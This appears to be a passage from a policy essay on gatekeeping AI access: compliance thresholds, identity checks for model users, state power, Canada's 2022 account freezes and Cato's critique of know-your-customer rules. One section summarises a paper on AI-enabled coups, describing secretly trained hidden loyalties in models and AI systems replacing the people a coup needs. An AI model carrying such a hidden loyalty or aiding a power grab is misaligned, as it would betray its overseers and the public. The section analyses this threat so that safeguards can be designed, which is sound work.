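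Anthropic's position is harder to explain this way, because it asked for rules that would bind itself and exempt its smaller competitors. It could still gain, because the rules would also bind OpenAI and Google, and might cost Anthropic less if it already does much of what they require. Its draft would also override some state laws. Small developers might welcome that too, since complying with many different state laws is a fixed cost. In a summary of their research, *How Much of a Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?*, Blair and Chung cite a finding that state licences reduce workers' moves between states by 36%, while national licences have no such effect.

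### Do thresholds spare small firms?

Supporters of AI regulation usually reply that it would apply only to the largest companies. Anthropic's framework, for instance, exempts developers with both less than $500 million in yearly AI revenue and less than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Illinois's law on frontier developers also uses a $500 million limit. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, but smaller ones that train frontier models must still publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents.

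The reply is mostly right for developers. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $2 million compliance bill is 0.4% of revenue, and a $10 million bill is 2%. The research test is useful because AI start-ups can be very large before they sell anything. It would cover a company that spends $1.2 billion on research and has no customers. A company that earns $100 million and spends $300 million on research would be exempt under both tests.

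A revenue threshold can discourage firms just below it from growing. Suppose that crossing it costs $10 million a year and that a developer makes a 20% profit on additional sales. Growing from $490 million to $510 million in revenue would earn the developer another $4 million but cost it $10 million, so it would have to pass $540 million to gain. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* recommends withdrawing small firms' relief more gradually for this reason. The problem is minor in AI while revenue grows so fast. A developer whose sales double every year would get from $490 million to $540 million in about seven weeks.

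Exempt firms may also have to follow some of the rules because their contracts require it. Baker Botts advises companies that build, buy or depend on advanced AI to discuss safety testing, incident reporting and security with their suppliers now, because it expects these subjects to shape future contracts. For example, a large developer could require a start-up that builds on its model to keep records and report incidents. The start-up would then have to do some of the same work as firms that aren't exempt, and it would have no regulator to ask for an exemption.

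The more serious weakness is that revenue measures how much a firm can afford to pay and is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A small group that retrains an open-weight model to attack hospitals may have no revenue. A government can lower the threshold to reach such a group, but it would then also reach thousands of harmless developers, for whom $2 million would be ruinous. A threshold based on computing power comes closer to measuring danger, although it too would miss a group that adapts a model someone else has trained.

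### Small users get no exemption

All of these thresholds apply to the company that makes the model, so they don't help a small customer when a rule restricts who may use it. The two founders with the security-testing business might earn $300,000 a year, but the developer whose cyber model they want earns billions, so it has to follow any rule on checking customers. If applying for access takes $15,000 of legal advice and staff time, the founders would spend 5% of their revenue on it, while a security company that earns $300 million would spend 0.005%. If the developer turns the founders down, they will have to use a worse model than the competitors it accepted.

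Exempting small customers from identity checks would not solve this, because most criminals are small customers too. An exemption for anyone with less than $1 million in revenue would cover nearly everyone the checks are meant to stop. Lawmakers can, however, exempt small developers and still cover most frontier models.

Governments can make the check cheaper to pass. Britain's compulsory identity check for company directors is free and takes a few minutes. For powerful models, though, the developer's own caution may matter more than the cost of applying. Suppose the developer expects to lose $50 million if a customer uses its model in a notorious attack. If it makes $2,000 a year from the founders, it will want to refuse them once it puts the chance of such misuse above 1 in 25,000. For a corporate customer worth $2 million a year, the break-even chance is 1 in 25. Even a developer with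 no bias against small customers could therefore accept a thousand times more risk from the large one.

A law that only increased the penalty for a bad decision would leave the founders worse off. If the expected loss from a bad decision rose to $500 million, the developer would refuse them over a 1 in 250,000 chance that approving them was a mistake, and it could hardly rule out a chance that small for anyone. A better rule would protect a developer from penalties if it had followed a published procedure that two honest people without a legal department could pass.

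## Do tighter gates give the state too much power?

Better ownership records, more inspectors and software that links refused applications would help a government catch launderers and smugglers, but they would also help one that wanted to shut its critics out of banking or business. How worrying this is depends on what stops officials from misusing these tools.

### Reach and restraint

In *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things a state's leaders can do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. A queen who can have anyone beheaded on a whim has great despotic power, but if she has few officials and bad roads, people who stay out of her sight are fairly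 safe. A modern tax office can find nearly everyone, but it has to follow the law when it does. Mann combined the two into four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal, such as medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic, such as modern capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial, such as ancient Rome | Authoritarian, such as the Soviet Union |

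Most gates add to the state's infrastructural power. When a statute makes banks identify their customers and courts can review how officials use the information, the state can do more, but its leaders are no less restrained. But Mann thought infrastructural and despotic power were linked in practice, and that the more binding rules a state can enforce, the more likely it is to have despotic power over individuals and perhaps over marginal groups, even in a democracy. For example, a charity with a frozen account usually can't bargain with the Treasury the way a large bank can.

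Mann also observed that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen. So a register built by a restrained government may well outlast that government. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) adds that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime.

Leaders can have despotic power over a gate without much infrastructure if only a few companies supply what it controls. The US export bureau lacks the staff to trace chips across Southeast Asia, but the export controls of June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw its two best models.

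### Bostrom's case for prevention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most far-reaching argument for strong gates in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Punishment would not deter everyone, and he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the consequences for themselves. At that rate, a country of 340 million would have at least 340 such people. A gate that stopped 99% of them would still let through three or four people who could each destroy a city.

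Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have widely varying motives. To show what reliable prevention might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officials intervene if they see something suspicious. It would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

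He does not recommend building it. He concedes that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views, and he does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh the harms. His argument supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. But a tag that can detect bomb-making can also record a meeting of dissidents, so the law would have to limit its use to such acts.

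The extreme case is a poor argument for slightly stricter bank checks, because a check that lets through one dangerous applicant in ten would not save a city. Bostrom's more modest proposals are more relevant to existing gates. He thinks targeted measures can give partial protection where a technology has few suppliers, and he suggests background checks in some laboratories, licences for amateur biology, and limiting DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers.

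The penalty matters as much as the accuracy of the check. Bostrom expects that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The bank check in the earlier calculation flagged about 111 harmless people for each dangerous one. That may be tolerable if they only face a delay in opening an account, but it would be monstrous if they went to prison.

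### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against "nonproliferation" in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use the term for policies that limit how many actors can have powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. The knowledge needed to build these models is already widespread and costs keep falling, so they expect governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the restrictions. Criminals could ignore a licence requirement. If most businesses relied on the same few permitted models, one weakness could also expose all of them, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

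They also argue, on principle, that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think predictions of AI catastrophe are such beliefs, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model for calculating the odds.

They prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and keep working. In cybersecurity this means finding and patching weaknesses, paying people who report them, and giving defenders good tools. They also want incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and several regulators instead of one.

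The Knight First Amendment Institute's later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* lists three marks of an extraordinary measure: it responds to a harm that has not yet happened, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. The June export controls had all three, since officials feared future attacks, restricted the developer rather than the attackers, and acted without a new law. A DNA-screening law passed by Congress would have only the first two.

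Narayanan and Kapoor want better screening of DNA orders, which they count as resilience because it protects a physical step whether or not the attacker used AI. Bostrom also supports this screening, which is one of the best-justified gates. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

Their alternative, resilience, has a practical weakness, which they acknowledge. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and protecting them requires sustained legislation, funding and coordination, which Washington does badly. If restricting a model gives defenders six months but a hospital needs three years to replace its software, the hospital will still be exposed when the six months end.

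The deeper disagreement is whether society could recover from the worst case. Resilience makes sense against fraud and most hacking, where a victim can restore a system and learn from the attack. It would not help much against Bostrom's easily made bomb. A government could support Narayanan and Kapoor's policy for bank fraud and Bostrom's for pandemic pathogens without contradicting itself. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that spreading AI widely might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course.

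### Canada freezes protesters' accounts

In early 2022, protesters against COVID-19 rules blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings for about three weeks. On February 14 the Canadian government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time. An economic order required banks, crowdfunding sites and other financial firms to freeze the assets of people directly or indirectly involved in the banned assemblies. The firms froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million.

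The firms did not need a judge's approval, and they had to work out for themselves which customers were involved. They also had to tell the police or the intelligence service about any property they had "reason to believe" such a person owned. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's judgment, the police supplied some names but otherwise advised the firms to "leverage the news". The people affected had no procedure for challenging any of this.

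A lower court ruled against the government in 2024. Canadian Lawyer reports that the judge considered "bare belief" too weak a basis for the measures and found that less intrusive alternatives existed. In January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) agreed that the government had exceeded its legal authority, because it had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that there was a national emergency or that existing laws were inadequate. The court also held that the information-sharing rules breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. It said the order had "effectively deputized" the financial firms as agents of the police.

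The same court did not regard the freezing itself as a search or seizure, because the constitutional protection covers privacy and the police learn nothing from a freeze alone. The freezes were still unlawful because the declaration that authorized them was unlawful. But if a future government had valid grounds for an emergency and froze accounts without collecting any information, this privacy right would not protect the account holders.

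The law is not settled. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on October 22 to hear the government's appeal, according to the docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). The government maintains that its measures were targeted, proportional and time-limited, according to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026). A public inquiry found in 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, as the Western Standard's *Ottawa appeals Emergencies Act decision to Supreme Court of Canada* notes. According to Droit-inc's *La Cour suprême se penchera sur la Loi sur les mesures d’urgence* (2026), the civil liberties association told Radio-Canada that it had never supported the convoy and accepted that the police had to clear the blockades.

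Whoever wins, Canada needed almost no new systems. Anti-money-laundering and sanctions rules already required its banks to know their customers and be able to block accounts, so the government only had to name a new target.

### Charities and the fear of terrorist money

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, FATF, which sets international anti-money-laundering standards, told governments to review their laws on non-profit organisations, which it called "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. Governments take FATF seriously because a bad evaluation can put a country on FATF's grey list and make foreign banks wary of dealing with that country.

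Some governments used the standard against groups they disliked. In December 2020, a year after a critical FATF evaluation, Turkey passed a law that let the interior minister suspend charity officials facing terrorism charges. Prosecutors had brought such charges against many government critics. In the weeks before its January 2021 election, Uganda froze the accounts of two organisations that were helping to monitor the vote, over alleged terrorist financing. It unfroze the accounts after the election.

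FATF had not asked for this. It grey-listed Turkey in 2021 anyway, and told it to keep its supervision from disrupting charities' legitimate work. FATF had dropped the phrase "particularly vulnerable" in 2016, and in 2023 it revised the standard to call for focused and proportionate measures. Both governments had other ways to harass charities, so the standard mainly gave them a respectable reason to do so. Their targets were the kind of weak group that Mann expected an infrastructurally powerful state to dominate, although neither country is the kind of restrained democracy he described.

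### China's network identity

Since 2017, Chinese websites have had to verify the identity of users who post. In July 2025 the police ministry and five other departments introduced a national system that verifies users centrally. A user proves who she is with an identity document and a face scan, and receives a code and a digital certificate. A website that accepts the certificate can confirm that her identity has been verified, generally without needing to see her name or identity number.

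This protects her from a careless or dishonest website but not from the state, because a government platform issues and verifies the certificate, which could let it link her activity across many services. The system is officially voluntary, but people may find it hard to refuse if most services prefer it. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared the 2024 draft to fitting a monitor to everyone's online behaviour. The social network Weibo then stopped Lao from posting.

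A European digital wallet also lets someone prove a fact about herself without handing over her passport. In Mann's terms, the Chinese and European systems can have similar infrastructural power even though their governments differ greatly in despotic power. A Chinese professor lost her account for suggesting that the system could be misused, whereas a European user can challenge misuse in an independent court.

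### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's terms barred military customers from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems.

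A government may choose its suppliers, and it is reasonable to argue that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the army uses its software. But the designation went beyond declining to buy, because it also discouraged military contractors from dealing with Anthropic. The company sued, and in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended the measures after finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law while it considered the case.

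Narayanan and Kapoor cite the designation as a worrying example of government control over AI. If officials will use a procurement rule to punish a company for its terms of service, they might use a power to license models in the same way. But the Pentagon made the designation without a licensing law, and the court could test the decision against a statutory definition of supply-chain risk.

### Cato's eight premises

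In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published a critique of know-your-customer rules for AI users. The critique breaks the case for such rules into eight premises and disputes all but the first.

1. **People are generally free to trade without the government prescribing what records they keep.** Supporters of checks can accept this too, since they propose an exception.

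2. **Some kinds of transaction are especially risky.** Cato doubts that regulators could separate risky "cyber-related activity" from routine work such as installing patches. Developers can avoid much of this problem by checking customers only for a separate model built for attack testing, so that people installing patches never meet the gate. This works only while the ordinary models refuse or cannot do the dangerous work.

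3. **Other remedies are inadequate.** Cato wants governments to try higher penalties, better enforcement and better security first. Penalties do little against an attacker abroad, and better security is worth having with or without KYC. But Cato is right that nobody has properly compared these remedies.

4. **Knowing more about customers reduces the risk.** Cato cites a year in which American bank-reporting rules cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the tax agency, the IRS. That is about 100,000 reports per investigation. The comparison leaves out other agencies that use the reports, though the evidence that these rules deter crime is weak in any case. A gate on a dangerous model relies less on later investigations, because it can refuse the customer at the start.

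5. **Gatekeepers can tell which customers are dangerous.** Cato imagines a tester hired by a hospital and a ransomware gang typing the same request to map the hospital's network. An identity check may not distinguish them, but proof of the hospital's consent could. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already ask applicants to place a code on the site to show that they control it, and an AI developer could ask for something similar. The gang could still turn to an open-weight model.

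6. **Gatekeepers will collect only what they need and will not misuse it.** Cato warns that developers' logs would reveal which firms were testing which systems and where the weaknesses lay, and that a thief could use them as a list of targets. Researchers might also stop asking legitimate questions. Shorter retention reduces this danger but also removes evidence that investigators may need after an attack. There is no complete answer to this objection.

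7. **Detection leads to enforcement.** An American subpoena carries little weight in many countries. A developer can close a foreign customer's account without one, so detection can be useful even if nobody goes to court. It is less useful against a criminal who simply opens another account.

8. **Enforcement serves the public.** Cato expects overstretched agencies to pursue start-ups instead of difficult foreign cases, which would protect incumbents. It also notes that the bank-reporting statute lets the Treasury designate institutions as agents of the government, and fears that AI developers could quietly acquire the same role. Canada's experience makes that fear credible. A law could limit what officials may demand of developers, but nobody can guarantee how a later government would enforce it.

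Cato's objections are much stronger against a duty to monitor everyone who does cyber work than against a check on a few users of an exceptionally dangerous model. Cato concedes that KYC may make sense when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems.

### When weak gates help a small group seize power

Fewer checks may not spread power more widely, though people who fear a powerful state often assume they would. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a reason in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wanted to seize a country has always needed soldiers, police and officials, and coups have failed because enough of them refused to help. If AI could do their work, a leader could seize power without their help.

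The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at a developer could secretly train a model to serve him, and that loyalty could persist after the government bought and deployed the model. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into military networks.

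Mann suspected that authoritarian regimes lost some infrastructural power by relying on despotic power, and pointed out that Britain mobilised its society more fully in the Second World War than Nazi Germany did. If AI systems replaced the people whose cooperation a regime needs, this limit on despotic power might largely disappear. Nothing like this has happened yet, and it would require AI to become far more capable and reliable at both physical and office work, but a country could not easily reverse the change afterwards.

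This is a reason to put gates around developers. An outside auditor who examines a model before the company uses it internally might find a hidden loyalty, even if the plotters never meant to release the model. It is also a reason not to let one office decide who may use the best models, because that gives the head of government the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors warn about. They would share powerful capabilities among several institutions and train models to refuse to help with a coup. They would also restrict how governments use AI, since a political leader is as capable of plotting a coup as a chief executive.

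### Which safeguards would have helped?

Canada's financial firms would have had to guess less if the order had told them how to identify the people it covered. Published criteria also give a court a standard for judging the government's decision, as the supply-chain statute did in Anthropic's case. The White House has published none for the partner lists it reportedly vets under Gold Eagle, so a rejected company has no published standard on which to base an appeal. But publishing a standard offers little protection if it is too broad. Turkey's published law allowed a charity official to be suspended on a terrorism charge alone.

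Appeals have to be quick. If a charity can pay wages for two months and its appeal takes three, it may have to close before it wins. The Ugandan groups got their money back only after the election. For urgent cases, a law could require a hearing within days and let people pay for food, rent and a lawyer in the meantime.

Judicial approval before a freeze would address this more directly. A government could still act, since the 280 accounts frozen in Canada over the eight days of the order come to 35 a day, which a few judges could review. Because the appeal court did not consider freezing an account to be a search or seizure, Parliament would have to require such approval explicitly. Judges may also approve too readily in a crisis. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) says that common-law courts have normally deferred reflexively when reviewing declarations of emergency.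 Lawfare treats Canada as an exception in a region where executives increasingly govern by emergency measures.

The time limit on Canada's emergency powers did more to protect protesters than the courts could. The government revoked the powers after nine days, and the Emergencies Act would have ended them after 30 unless the government renewed them. The first court ruling came almost two years later. FATF's standard on charities had no expiry date, and its claim that charities were particularly vulnerable stayed in place for 15 years. An automatic end date makes a government justify a measure again after the alarm has passed, though legislatures can renew measures out of habit.

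Limits on data retention would not have prevented the Canadian freezes, because the banks used current records. Such limits matter more for AI developers' logs and for a system like China's, where a long history can reveal someone's associates and opinions. A developer could delete ordinary users' detailed logs after 30 days and keep only the information needed to recognise people it had refused if they returned. This would preserve much of the protection against repeated attempts without storing everyone's questions for years.

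A digital credential can reduce the information the gatekeeper collects. A trusted body checks a person's documents once and signs a set of facts about her, such as her age or her authorisation to test software. Her phone can then prove that she holds a valid credential containing the required fact by using a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The gatekeeper checks the proof against the issuer's public key. It doesn't learn her name, and the issuer doesn't need to know where she used the credential. China's system hides the name from the website but doesn't prevent the issuer from learning where the credential is used.

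Such credentials can also let a company recognise someone it has already refused. The phone can produce a code that stays the same at one company but differs at every other, so a company would notice repeated attempts, but two companies could not use the codes to combine their records. A criminal could still borrow an honest person's credential, and no credential can prove what a customer intends to do.

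The body that issues the credential also gains the power to deny people access. If two founders need a single credential to open a bank account, rent compute and use a cyber model, an official who revokes it can close their business in a day. The issuer should have to give reasons for revoking a credential, and the credential should normally keep working until an independent judge has heard the appeal.
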